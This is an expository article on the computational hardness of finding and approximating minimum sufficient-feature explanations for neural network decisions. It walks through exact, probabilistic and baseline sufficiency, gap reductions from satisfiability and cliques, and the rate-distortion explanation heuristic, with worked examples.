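# How hard it is to approximate the smallest explanation of a neural network's decision

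## What a smallest explanation is, and what it means to approximate it

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, and a neural network is one way to compute such a function. Each input consists of n features, such as the pixels of an image or the answers on a loan application. One way to explain a classifier's decision is to name a few features of the input that settle it, so that the decision stays the same however the other features change. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers. The editor could tell an author that the paper was rejected because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which are enough for rejection whatever else is in the paper.

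A set of features that settles a decision in this way is a sufficient set. The literature more often calls it a sufficient reason, and logicians call it an implicant. The complete input is always a sufficient set, because fixing every feature leaves nothing to vary, but it is useless as an explanation. Smaller sets are more informative, so researchers look for the smallest one. The mathematical question is how much computation this takes, and whether finding a set of roughly the smallest size is easier.

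### Three kinds of sufficiency

Whether a set is sufficient depends on what happens to the features outside it. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the definitions in use into three kinds. A function of three yes-or-no features is enough to show how they differ. It comes from Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*:

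f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃

The output is 1 on five of the eight possible inputs, namely the four with x₃ = 0 and (1,1,1). We use one of these, (1,1,0), as an example.

A set S of features is exactly sufficient for an input x if fixing those features at their values in x keeps the decision the same for every possible setting of the other features. In symbols, f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z, where (x_S; z) is the input that takes the features in S from x and all others from z. At (1,1,0), feature 3 alone is exactly sufficient, because x₃ = 0 makes NOT x₃ true. Features 1 and 2 together are also exactly sufficient, but feature 1 alone is not, since the input (1,0,1) also has x₁ = 1 and its output is 0. This strict definition suits safety-critical systems, where a single overlooked counterexample may matter. For continuous features such as pixel brightness, a common variant lets the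 other features vary only within a small distance of the original input.

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, notes that exactly sufficient sets are usually too big in practice. Probabilistic sufficiency requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values, so δ = 1 gives exact sufficiency. With uniform random values, fixing feature 1 at its value in the input (1,1,0) keeps the output at 1 in three cases out of four, so the set {1} is sufficient for δ = 0.75 but not for δ = 0.8. The empty set reaches a probability of 5/8, the share of all inputs with output 1.

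Baseline sufficiency replaces the features outside the set with their values in one fixed reference input, such as a black image or, in a language model, a row of the mask tokens that stand for missing words. Checking a set then takes only one run of the network, but the answer depends heavily on the reference. With the reference (0,1,1), feature 1 alone is sufficient at (1,1,0), because the mixed input is (1,1,1). With (0,0,0), even the empty set is sufficient, because the reference itself has output 1.

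| Features held at (1,1,0) | Exactly sufficient | Probability that the output stays 1 | Sufficient against (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 5/8 | no |
| 1 | no | 3/4 | yes |
| 2 | no | 3/4 | no |
| 3 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | yes | 1 | yes |
| any other set | yes | 1 | yes |

Adding features to an exactly sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. Probabilistic and baseline sufficiency lack this property, called monotonicity. At the input (1,1,1), f also outputs 1, and if no features are fixed, the output stays 1 with probability 5/8. Fixing feature 3 at 1 lowers this probability to 1/4, because it makes NOT x₃ false. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, the empty set is sufficient, but adding feature 3 makes it insufficient.

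### Minimum sets and subset-minimal sets

"Smallest" has two meanings. A minimum set has the fewest features of any sufficient set. A subset-minimal set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any features are removed. At (1,1,0), the sets {3} and {1,2} are both subset-minimal for exact sufficiency, but only {3} is a minimum set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses a function of the same shape to distinguish the two notions.

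A subset-minimal set can contain nearly every input feature even when a minimum set contains only one. Consider the function x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND … AND xₙ) at the input where every feature is 1. Feature 1 alone is a minimum set. The other n − 1 features together are also exactly sufficient, and they form a subset-minimal set because dropping any one of them allows the output to become 0. With 1,000 features, a method that deletes features one at a time may end with an explanation of one feature or of 999, depending on the order in which it tries them.

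Without monotonicity, deletion can also stop at a set that is not subset-minimal. Consider a function of two features that outputs 1 when they are equal, and the input (1,1). Suppose each feature, when drawn at random, is independently 1 with probability 0.1. Holding both features always keeps the output, holding only one keeps it with probability 0.1, and holding neither keeps it with probability 0.82, since both features are then usually 0. For δ = 0.8, neither feature can be deleted from the full set on its own, even though the empty set is sufficient. Confirming that a probabilistically sufficient set is subset-minimal may require checking all its subsets, and their number doubles with each added feature.

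Even in the exact case, there can be too many candidates to list. The majority function on an odd number of features outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1. At the all-ones input, every set containing just over half of the features is subset-minimal. For 21 features, there are 352,716 such sets of 11 features each, and Bassan and colleagues report that this number grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

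### The approximation factor

An approximation algorithm may miss the minimum but comes with a bound on how far it misses. Its approximation factor is the largest ratio, over all the networks and inputs it might receive, between the size it returns and the minimum size. An algorithm with factor 2 never returns a set more than twice as large as necessary. (If the empty set is sufficient, the usual convention counts the minimum as 1, to keep the ratio defined.)

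Returning all n features always gives a valid explanation, and its approximation factor is at most n because the smallest explanation has at least one feature. A guarantee is therefore useful only if its factor is clearly below n. A factor of n/2 would hardly help with a 10,000-pixel image. Hardness theorems in this area usually concern factors of the form n^(1−α) for a small positive constant α. For n = 10,000, n^0.9 is about 4,000 and n^0.5 is 100. A theorem that excludes n^(1−α) for every positive α leaves open only improvements on n that are smaller than any fixed power of n, such as a factor of n/log n.

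### P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no problems. The yes-or-no version of finding a minimum set is to decide, given a network, an input and a number k, whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists. Anyone who can find a minimum set can solve this by counting its features and comparing the total with k, so finding minimum sets is at least as hard.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. For explanation problems, the input length includes the length of the network's description, with all its weights.

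NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking an assignment is quick, even though finding one that works may take a long time. Baseline sufficiency also leads to a problem in NP, because the proof of a "yes" is the set itself, and we can check it by running the network once.

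A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment, since a single falsifying assignment proves that it isn't. Checking whether a given set of features is exactly sufficient is also in coNP, because one setting of the other features that flips the decision proves that the set is not sufficient. Barceló and colleagues showed that for neural networks this check is as hard as any problem in coNP. They turn a formula into a network, pick an input with output 1, and check whether the empty set is sufficient. It is sufficient exactly when the formula is always true.

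Σ₂ᵖ lies one level above NP. It contains the problems of deciding whether some choice works against every reply. In the minimum-set problem under exact sufficiency, the choice is a set of at most k features, and the replies are all the settings of the remaining features. Even a correctly guessed set must still be checked, and checking it is a coNP problem. Σ₂ᵖ can also be defined as NP with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP problem in one step.

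A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are different, though researchers strongly believe it. Hardness results are conditional for this reason. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would make P and NP equal, and Σ₂ᵖ would then shrink to P as well, which is what complexity theorists mean by a collapse. (Parameterized classes, a separate family, also take the size of the explanation into account when they measure running time.)

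### How a gap reduction works

A translation that proves it is hard to find the exact minimum may not prove that it is hard to approximate. Suppose the translation turns satisfiable formulas into networks whose minimum set has 50 features, and unsatisfiable ones into networks whose minimum set has 51. An algorithm would have to find the exact minimum to distinguish the two cases. An algorithm that approximates the minimum within a factor of 2 could return 60 features in both.

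A gap reduction translates satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas into instances whose smallest sufficient sets differ greatly in size. Suppose a polynomial-time translation turns every satisfiable formula into a network and an input with a sufficient set of at most 20 features, and every unsatisfiable formula into a network and an input whose sufficient sets all have more than 5,000. Suppose also that a polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest sufficient set within a factor of 100. We could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by translating it, running the algorithm and counting the features it returns. The count would be at most 100 × 20 = 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and more than 5,000 if it isn't. This would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

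If we replace 20 with k and 5,000 with m, the same argument rules out every approximation factor up to m/k. In actual reductions, k and m both grow with the formula, and the aim is to make m/k as close to n as possible. The argument uses only the size of the returned set, so it also applies to algorithms that estimate the minimum size without producing a set. Some reductions do the reverse, giving small sets for "no" and large ones for "yes".

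Researchers have proved hardness results with very wide gaps. Kozachinskiy restates one such result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases for a circuit with n features. In one, some set of at most n^ε features is sufficient with probability 1 − ε. In the other, no set of fewer than n − n^ε features is sufficient even with probability ε. For a million features and ε = 1/3, these sizes are 100 and 999,900.

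### From logical circuits to ReLU networks

Reductions of this kind start from logical formulas, and the claims are about neural networks. Barceló and colleagues give the translation that connects them. A ReLU unit, the standard building block of modern networks, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces negative results by zero: relu(t) = max(0, t). On inputs that are 0 or 1, such units reproduce the logical gates exactly:

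- NOT x = relu(1 − x)
- x₁ AND … AND xₘ = relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1))
- x₁ OR … OR xₘ = relu(1 − relu(1 − x₁ − … − xₘ))

The AND unit is positive only if all m inputs are 1, in which case it equals 1. The OR line follows from writing OR as "not all inputs are false". If a gate needs a value from several layers back, a chain of units with weight 1 and constant 0 copies the value forward. Any connection that a standard layered network requires but the circuit lacks gets weight 0. A final threshold unit gives the yes-or-no output. The translation takes polynomial time, so the network is at most polynomially larger than the circuit.

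Wäldchen and colleagues draw the resulting network for the three-feature function above. One hidden unit computes a = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is x₁ AND x₂, and another computes b = relu(1 − x₃), which is NOT x₃. The output is 1 − relu(1 − a − b). At (1,1,0), a and b are both 1, so the output is 1. At (0,1,1), they are both 0, so the output is 0.

The circuit and the network have the same input features and agree on every input, so they have the same sufficient sets under all three definitions. Any gap proved for circuits therefore also holds for ReLU networks, with the same n and the same factor.

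### The exact problem, and what "hard" covers

For exact sufficiency, Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a multilayer network has a sufficient set of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For a single linear unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the minimum set.

The linear case is easy because each feature's contribution is independent of the others. Take weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, a threshold of 6, and the input with all four features equal to 1. In the worst case, every feature outside the set drops to 0. Holding the first feature guarantees a sum of 5, which is too little, and holding the first two guarantees 8. No other pair guarantees a larger sum, so we can sort the features by how much each one protects the decision and add them in that order until the decision is guaranteed. In a multilayer network,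 the value of holding one feature can depend on all the others, so in general no such ranking exists.

The hardness proof starts from a problem about formulas in which only certain variables may appear in the explanation. A sufficient set for a network may use any feature, so a direct translation would allow explanations that the original problem forbids. Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making k + 1 versions of each forbidden variable, building one version of the formula for each, and joining the formulas with AND. A set of k features cannot include forbidden variables from all k + 1 versions, so in at least one version it contains only permitted variables, and these must be sufficient on their own.

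Results of this kind, for both exact and approximate minimum sets, concern the worst case, so they rule out an algorithm whose guarantee holds for every network and every input. They leave open whether a method could come close to the minimum on most of the networks people train. The networks in the proofs are built from logical formulas rather than trained on data. The results also describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and give no figure for a particular network with, say, 784 input pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general, but they still take their own result as strong evidence that anything beyond heuristics will need further restrictions on the problem.

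## Explanations that hold for most settings of the other features

Exactly sufficient sets tend to be large. In image classification, for example, an attacker can often flip the decision by altering one small region of a picture. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that an exactly sufficient set must therefore cover much of the picture, even when the object that led to the decision is small. Probabilistic sufficiency allows such rare settings of the other features to change the decision, as long as the decision stays the same with probability at least δ.

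The relaxed definition allows smaller explanations, but the same paper proves that finding one of nearly minimum size is still hard in the worst case. Let d be the number of features (n in the previous section), each of them 0 or 1, and let the features outside the set take independent, uniformly random values. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1 and every α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the size of the minimum set within a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP. This rules out any substantial improvement on the trivial answer of returning all d features. The group first published the result in 2019 and the journal version in 2021.

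### Copies and padding

The proof is a gap reduction from satisfiability. It turns a formula Φ with variables u₁, …, u_t into a circuit, and hence a ReLU network, that has a small sufficient set only if Φ is satisfiable. The reduction must handle the fact that an assignment can make each variable true or false, whereas an explanation can only hold a feature at its value in the given input or leave it random.

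Wäldchen and colleagues choose the input in which every feature is 1, so holding a feature always means holding it at 1. They then replace each variable of the formula by an AND of q new features, which we can call its copies:

uᵢ = uᵢ,₁ AND uᵢ,₂ AND … AND uᵢ,q

If we hold all q copies, uᵢ is true. If we leave all of them random, uᵢ is almost always false, because it is true only when q fair coin flips all come up 1, which has probability 2^(−q).

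Two problems remain. The formula may be false when all its variables are true, in which case the network would output 0 at the chosen input. And nothing yet forces the explanation to be large when Φ is unsatisfiable. The padding construction solves both by joining the formula, with an OR, to an AND of M further features:

Φ′ = Φ(u₁, …, u_t) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_M)

At the all-ones input, the second half of Φ′ is true, so Φ′ outputs 1 whether or not Φ can be satisfied. The M padding features therefore always form a sufficient set, and it remains to determine whether a much smaller one exists.

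Suppose that Φ has a satisfying assignment. We hold fixed the copies of every variable that this assignment makes true and leave everything else random. This takes at most tq features. Those variables are then certain to be true, and each variable that should be false is true with probability 2^(−q). At most t variables should be false, so the chance that any of them is true is at most t × 2^(−q). If we set q to log₂(t/(1−δ)), rounded up to a whole number, this chance is at most 1 − δ, so the formula is true with probability at least δ.

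Now suppose that Φ has no satisfying assignment. Then Φ is false whatever values the copies take, so Φ′ outputs 1 only if every padding feature is 1. If an explanation leaves j padding features free, this happens with probability 2^(−j), so the explanation can leave only a few of the M padding features free.

### A formula with ten variables

If t = 10 and δ = 0.9, then t/(1−δ) = 100. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so q = 7 and the ten variables have 70 copies in all. We add 10,002 padding features, for a total of 10,072.

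If the formula is satisfiable, at most 70 features suffice. Each false variable comes out true with probability 1/128, so the chance of any error is at most 10/128, or about 0.08, and the decision stays the same with probability at least 0.92. With six copies per variable, this argument would fail because the error bound would rise to 10/64, or about 0.16.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, fixing any set of at most 10,000 features leaves at least two padding features free, so the decision stays the same with probability at most 1/4. Fixing 10,001 padding features raises this to 1/2. The probability exceeds 0.9 only when all 10,002 are fixed, and it is then 1.

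The two cases differ by a ratio of more than 10,000 to 70, so any approximation algorithm with a factor of at most 142 would tell them apart.

To reach d^(1−α), Wäldchen and colleagues add more padding. Write k = tq for the size of the small set and m for the size that every sufficient set must exceed if Φ is unsatisfiable. The padding consists of m + p features, where p is a small constant (2 in the example), so d = k + m + p. The argument works if k × d^(1−α) is less than m. Because 1 − α is below 1, the power of the sum is at most the sum of the powers:

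k × d^(1−α) ≤ k × k^(1−α) + k × m^(1−α) + k × p^(1−α)

The middle term equals m × k/m^α, which is less than m/2 when m exceeds (2k)^(1/α). The other two terms together are at most m/2 if m is at least 2k(k^(1−α) + p^(1−α)). Any m that meets both conditions is large enough. For a fixed α, the smallest such m is polynomial in the length of the formula, so the translation runs in polynomial time.

The exponent 1/α makes the padding grow quickly. With k = 70, the recipe asks for m = 19,601 at α = 0.5, but for about 3 × 10²¹ at α = 0.1. At realistic sizes the construction produces a more modest gap than the theorem's wording may suggest. A formula with 300 variables needs 12 copies of each at δ = 0.9, so k is 3,600. In a network with a million features, the ratio between the two cases is then about 277, whereas d^0.9 is about 250,000. (The formula with ten variables is only an illustration, since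 a computer can try all its 1,024 assignments at once.)

Kozachinskiy later split the proof into two independent steps, one for the copies and one for the padding, and reused the padding to extend the result to decision trees.

### The probability gap

One objection to hardness results about probabilities is that the hardness may come only from borderline cases. To decide whether a set is sufficient for δ = 0.9, an algorithm must determine whether at least 90% of all settings of the free features keep the decision. With 1,000 free features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, and the set may miss the threshold by a single one. Such cases are very hard to decide, but they matter little to someone who wants an explanation, and the choice of 0.9 was somewhat arbitrary anyway.

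Wäldchen and colleagues answer the objection by adding a probability gap γ. An algorithm now has to accept sets that keep the decision with probability at least δ and reject those that keep it with probability below δ − γ. Either answer is acceptable between the two values. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.4, the algorithm must accept at 0.9 or above and reject below 0.5.

Random sampling solves this easier checking problem. We hold the features in the set, draw random values for the others, run the network, and repeat this N times. We accept the set if the share of runs that keep the decision is at least δ − γ/2, the midpoint of the gap. A wrong verdict requires the observed share to differ from the true probability by at least γ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, limits the chance of this to e^(−Nγ²/2). For an error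 of at most 1/3, it is enough to take

N = 2 ln 3 / γ², rounded up.

For γ = 0.4 this gives 14 samples, and we accept if at least 10 of them keep the decision. For γ = 0.1 it gives 220. Taking more samples also makes the result more reliable. At γ = 0.4, 173 samples bring the probability of error below one in a million, by the same inequality. The formula does not depend on the number of features, so the check needs no more samples for a large image than for a small one.

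Yet the minimum size is just as hard to approximate with the gap as without it. The relaxed task is to find a number k such that some set of k features reaches at least δ − γ and no smaller set reaches δ. In the example with 10,072 features, some set of 70 or fewer reaches 0.9 if the formula is satisfiable, and no set of up to 10,000 reaches 0.5 if it isn't. The second case holds because the constant p is the number of spare padding features needed to push the probability below δ − γ when they are all free. An algorithm for the relaxed task therefore still has to distinguish 70 or fewer features from more than 10,000.

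The difficulty therefore lies in searching among sets of features. A better way to estimate probabilities would not remove it, since estimating them to the required precision already takes little computation.

### Finding the exact minimum

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, without either relaxation, deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Their 2019 version proved this only for δ of at least 1/2. NP^PP, a class well above NP, contains the problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine can solve with an oracle for PP. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether a randomised polynomial-time computation outputs "yes" in more than half of its possible runs. The NP part comes from choosing a set, and the PP part from checking its probability exactly. The probability gap replaces PP with BPP, the class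 of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with an error probability of at most 1/3.

The completeness proof starts from a problem about formulas whose variables fall into two groups. The task is to decide whether some assignment to the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the second. Here too, an explanation can only hold features at their input values, so this proof turns each variable of the first group into a pair of features, one with value 0 in the input and one with value 1. Holding one or the other chooses the variable's value.

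When the features are random, the members of a pair may disagree. If any pair does, an additional random feature determines whether the output flips. The settings with a disagreement therefore split evenly between 0 and 1, so the majority output depends only on the settings in which every pair agrees. Further steps ensure that the explanation's k features come from these pairs and change the threshold from 1/2 to δ.

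### When an extra feature makes an explanation worse

The inapproximability proof depends on the lack of monotonicity in probabilistic sufficiency. A function of two features is enough to show how:

g(a, b) = (NOT a) OR b

At the input (1,1) the output is 1. If we hold no features fixed, the output is 1 in three of the four cases, so the empty set scores 3/4. If we hold a at 1, the output equals b, and the score falls to 1/2. For δ = 0.7, the empty set is therefore sufficient but {a} is not.

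The value a = 1 counts against the output, because a = 0 would have guaranteed it. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this with a picture of a cat and a dog that the classifier labels "cat". Pixels from the cat support this label, but adding pixels from the dog to the explanation makes the label less certain.

The copies in the proof greatly amplify this effect. If a and b are each replaced by an AND of seven features and the input is all ones, then with nothing held, a is almost always false and g is true with probability about 0.992. Holding the seven copies of a at 1 makes a true, and g is then true only if all seven copies of b are 1, so the probability drops to about 0.008.

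A satisfying assignment that sets some variables to false corresponds to an explanation that must leave out the copies of those variables. If adding features could never make an explanation insufficient, we could add all the missing copies, which would set every variable of the formula to true. A small sufficient set could then exist only if the formula was true under that one assignment. A single evaluation can check this, so the translation would no longer contain a hard problem.

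That happens at δ = 1 because exact sufficiency is monotone. Ten variables need 7 copies each at δ = 0.9 and 24 each at δ = 0.999999, but no finite number is enough at δ = 1, because the free copies can always all equal 1. The theorem covers every δ below 1, but hardness for exact sufficiency requires a different proof.

Deleting features one at a time can also stop too early when the random values are uniform. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three features. Their function outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. At the input (1,1,1), holding all three features keeps the output with certainty, holding any two keeps it with probability 1/2, and holding none keeps it with probability 5/8. For δ = 5/8, a deletion algorithm that starts from all three features stops at once,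 although the empty set is sufficient.

Choosing the least harmful deletion at each step does not help in this example, since all three deletions are equally harmful. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal probabilistically sufficient set for every neural network and input, even if the random values come from a finite data set.

Bassan and colleagues also show that monotonicity returns if we average over inputs. They draw an input at random, hold a set of features at that input's values, and measure how likely the output is to stay the same. For the function g, this probability averages 5/8 over all four inputs when nothing is held and 3/4 when a is held. Holding a therefore raises the probability on average, even though it does the opposite at (1,1). However, the average describes the network as a whole and may reveal little about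 a single decision.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns only the worst case, but Wäldchen and colleagues argue in the journal version that it should still be taken seriously. The hard networks have a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, so limiting depth or weight size would not exclude them. Excluding them would require subtler restrictions tied to the structure of the training data, which they judge is not yet understood well enough. Until it is, they see no alternative to heuristics with thorough numerical tests.

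They also discuss how to choose the random values. The theorem uses uniform ones, but a practitioner might prefer to fill in the missing part of a picture with something realistic. Suppose a faulty classifier recognises boats by the water around them. If the filling always comes from pictures of boats on water, then fixing only the boat's pixels still produces a picture with water, so the decision stays the same and the boat appears to be the reason. If the filling ignores the connection between boats and water, the decision stays the same only when the explanation includes the water's pixels, which reveals the fault. Uniform noise also has a drawback, since it produces pictures unlike any that the network saw in training.

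In their view, a good explanation should contain a minimum set, but the set alone is not a complete explanation. An input with redundant evidence may have several minimum sets. Even a unique minimum set can be unstable, because a slight change in δ may lead to a set that shares no features with the old one.

In the later blog post *Interactive Classification 5*, Wäldchen recommends selecting features with a heuristic and then confirming that they keep the decision with high probability. He compares this with training a neural network, which is also hard in theory but usually works, and a test set shows whether it has. Sampling can similarly confirm the probability in a few hundred runs, but it can't show whether a much smaller set would have been enough. In the network with 10,072 features, the set of all 10,002 padding features passes every such check, whether or not 70 features would have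 been enough.

### The rate-distortion explainer

The group that proved the theorem also built a heuristic of this kind. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) treat an explanation as a compressed version of the input. A sender transmits only some of the pixels, and a receiver fills in the rest at random. The aim is for the network to give the result nearly the same score as the original. In information theory, the amount transmitted is called the rate and the resulting error is called the distortion.

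For a set S, the distortion is the expected value of half the squared change in the network's score:

D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

Here Φ is the network, x is the original input, and y agrees with x on S and is random elsewhere. If the output is only 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 when the decision flips and 0 when it doesn't. D(S) is then half the probability of a flip, so S is sufficient for δ exactly when D(S) is at most (1 − δ)/2, which is 0.05 for δ = 0.9. Finding the smallest set within a given distortion is therefore the same problem as finding the smallest sufficient set, and just as hard.

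The method, called RDE for rate-distortion explanation, makes the problem manageable by changing it in two ways. It replaces the choice between holding and not holding a feature by a relevance score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and mixes the original value with a random one in that proportion. It then looks for scores that make

D(s) + λ (s₁ + … + s_d)

as small as possible, where λ sets the price of relevance. The function is now continuous, so gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, applies to it. Gradient descent ends at a point where small changes bring no further improvement, which need not be the best point overall.

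RDE also needs the expected distortion at every step. Sampling may take too long for large inputs, so the method approximates the distortion layer by layer. It assumes that the values entering each layer have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, computes the mean and variance of the layer's output, and passes on a Gaussian that matches them. Weighted sums preserve the Gaussian shape, but ReLU units do not. If a Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance 1 enters a ReLU unit, the output is exactly 0 half of the time and never negative. The Gaussian that replaces it has a mean of about 0.40 and puts roughly a quarter of its probability below zero.

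A different family of distributions would not remove this error. Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, prove that ReLU layers preserve a family of distributions only if the layers are one unit wide, the distributions are concentrated on finitely many points (which amounts to sampling), or the family's parameters behave too erratically for practical computation.

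Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE against seven established methods on handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and colour photographs from STL-10. Each method ranked the pixels of an image by relevance. The researchers then started from a random image, restored the original pixels from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the distortion fell, averaging over 50 images from each data set. On the digits, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. On the photographs, RDE had the lowest distortion while few pixels had been restored, but other methods reached lower distortion later. For a handwritten six, RDE highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes the digit from a zero or an eight.

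RDE found smaller explanations than its competitors on the images tested. Nobody knows the minimum for these networks, so the tests cannot measure how close RDE comes to it. Macdonald and colleagues write that the hardness theorem justifies using heuristics. The theorem explains why their method has no guarantee, but it is not evidence that heuristics return small sets.

Later versions give the user more control over size. In the original method, the number of relevant pixels depends indirectly on λ, which must be tuned by hand. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, instead set a limit k on the sum of the scores and minimise the distortion within it. The sum is still only a stand-in for the number of features, since a limit of 50 allows 50 pixels with a score of 1 or 100 pixels with a score of ½. Two of their variants use many values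 of k, one by averaging the solutions for different limits and the other by searching directly for a good ranking of the pixels. Both did better than the original RDE in the pixel-restoring test. The distortion function is not convex, so these algorithms too find only local minima, which may not be the best solutions overall. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a further extension, CartoonX, which assigns relevance to wavelets (components that capture image structure at different scales) instead of single pixels. It can help to reveal what in a picture led a network to misclassify it.

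## Explanations measured against one fixed reference input

Many practical methods fill in the features outside an explanation with values from a single fixed reference input, such as a black image, rather than with random values. Sufficiency measured this way is called baseline sufficiency, and checking it takes one run of the network.

Fixing the reference input makes the exact problem easier in the formal sense. Bassan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a baseline-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP-complete, which places it below the corresponding problems for exact and probabilistic sufficiency. They also state that, for every ε > 0, approximating the minimum size within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard, where n is the number of features. This statement is correct. Their proof of it does not establish the factor, but another proof in their appendix does after a small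 change.

### The reduction from cliques

The printed proof starts from graphs. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge, and a classic theorem says that the size of the largest clique is NP-hard to approximate within n^(1−ε), where n is the number of vertices. Bassan and colleagues give each vertex u a feature x_u. For every pair of vertices u and v without an edge, they write the condition

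(NOT x_u) OR (NOT x_v)

and they join all these conditions by AND. The input is all zeros, so the output is 1, and the reference is all ones.

Holding a feature keeps it at 0, and leaving it out turns it into 1. The output stays 1 as long as the left-out vertices form a clique, meaning that every two of them share an edge. The smallest explanation therefore consists of all the vertices outside a largest clique, so finding the exact minimum is NP-hard.

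The approximation factor does not carry over, because taking the complement changes the ratio between sizes. If a graph has 10,000 vertices and its largest clique has either 1,000 vertices or 10, the smallest explanation has 9,000 features or 9,990, respectively. A ratio of 100 between the clique sizes becomes a ratio of 1.11 between the explanation sizes.

A simple algorithm comes within a factor of 2 on all these networks. An explanation must contain at least one vertex from every pair without an edge, so it is a vertex cover of the complement graph (the graph that joins exactly those pairs). The algorithm repeatedly picks an unjoined pair with neither vertex in the explanation yet and adds both, until no such pair remains. The pairs it picks do not overlap, and every explanation contains at least one vertex from each, so the result is at most twice the minimum size. The algorithm can work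 without seeing the formula, because if we set only x_u and x_v to 1 and run the network, the output is 0 exactly when u and v are unjoined, so n(n−1)/2 runs reveal the whole graph.

Unless P = NP, then, no argument that uses only these networks can prove a factor above 2 to be NP-hard. The clique argument is the one in the paper's third version, from March 2025. (The appendix of that version also restates the theorem with the weaker factor n^(1/2−ε), but its lemma on baselines gives n^(1−ε).)

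### A reduction with the full gap

Bassan and colleagues use a different network to prove that the exact problem is NP-complete. It computes the OR of a formula Φ and an AND of the same variables, with all ones as the input and all zeros as the reference. They can assume that Φ is false when all its variables are true, since otherwise a single evaluation shows that it is satisfiable. If some other assignment satisfies Φ, holding the variables that it makes true is enough, and there are at most n − 1 of them. If Φ is unsatisfiable, only the full set of n features works. Because the smallest explanations in the two cases can differ by only one feature, this proof does not show that the problem is hard to approximate.

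The gap widens if the AND gets its own variables, as in the padding construction for probabilistic explanations. Let Φ have t variables, and add m new features:

f(u, v) = Φ(u₁, …, u_t) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_m)

The input is again all ones and the reference all zeros. We first evaluate Φ at all zeros. If Φ is true there, we know it is satisfiable, so we can assume it is false there. The reference then has output 0, and the empty set is not sufficient.

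If Φ has a satisfying assignment, we hold the variables that it makes true and set all other features to 0. The formula then receives exactly this assignment, so the output is 1, and the smallest explanation has at most t features. If Φ has no satisfying assignment, the output can be 1 only when all m padding features are 1, so the smallest explanation has exactly m features.

This proof is simpler than the probabilistic one, which needs several copies of each variable because a left-out feature might be 1 by chance. For 20 variables and δ = 0.9, the probabilistic proof uses 8 copies of each, or 160 features. Here a left-out feature is always 0, so 20 features are enough.

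With t = 20 and m = 160,000, the minimum is either at most 20 or exactly 160,000, so any algorithm with a factor below 8,000 would tell the two cases apart. The network has n = 160,020 features, so the example excludes factors of n^0.5, which is about 400, and n^0.7, which is about 4,400. It does not quite exclude n^0.75, which is about 8,001, but adding 60 more padding features would.

For a general ε, an algorithm with factor n^(1−ε) returns at most t × n^(1−ε) features when Φ is satisfiable, and we need this to be less than m. If m is at least t, then n = t + m is at most 2m, and so

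t × n^(1−ε) ≤ t × (2m)^(1−ε) < 2t × m^(1−ε) = m × (2t / m^ε).

The right-hand side is at most m when m ≥ (2t)^(1/ε). For a fixed ε, this bound is polynomial in t, so the translation runs in polynomial time and the theorem follows. The padding adds only one AND unit to the ReLU network, so the number of layers does not grow with m.

The bound on m is loose. For t = 20 and ε = 1/4, it requires 2,560,000 padding features, about sixteen times as many as necessary. As in the probabilistic case, the padding grows quickly as ε shrinks, but the gap is wider at realistic sizes. A formula with 300 variables in a network with a million features gives a ratio of about 3,300, compared with about 277 for the probabilistic construction at δ = 0.9.

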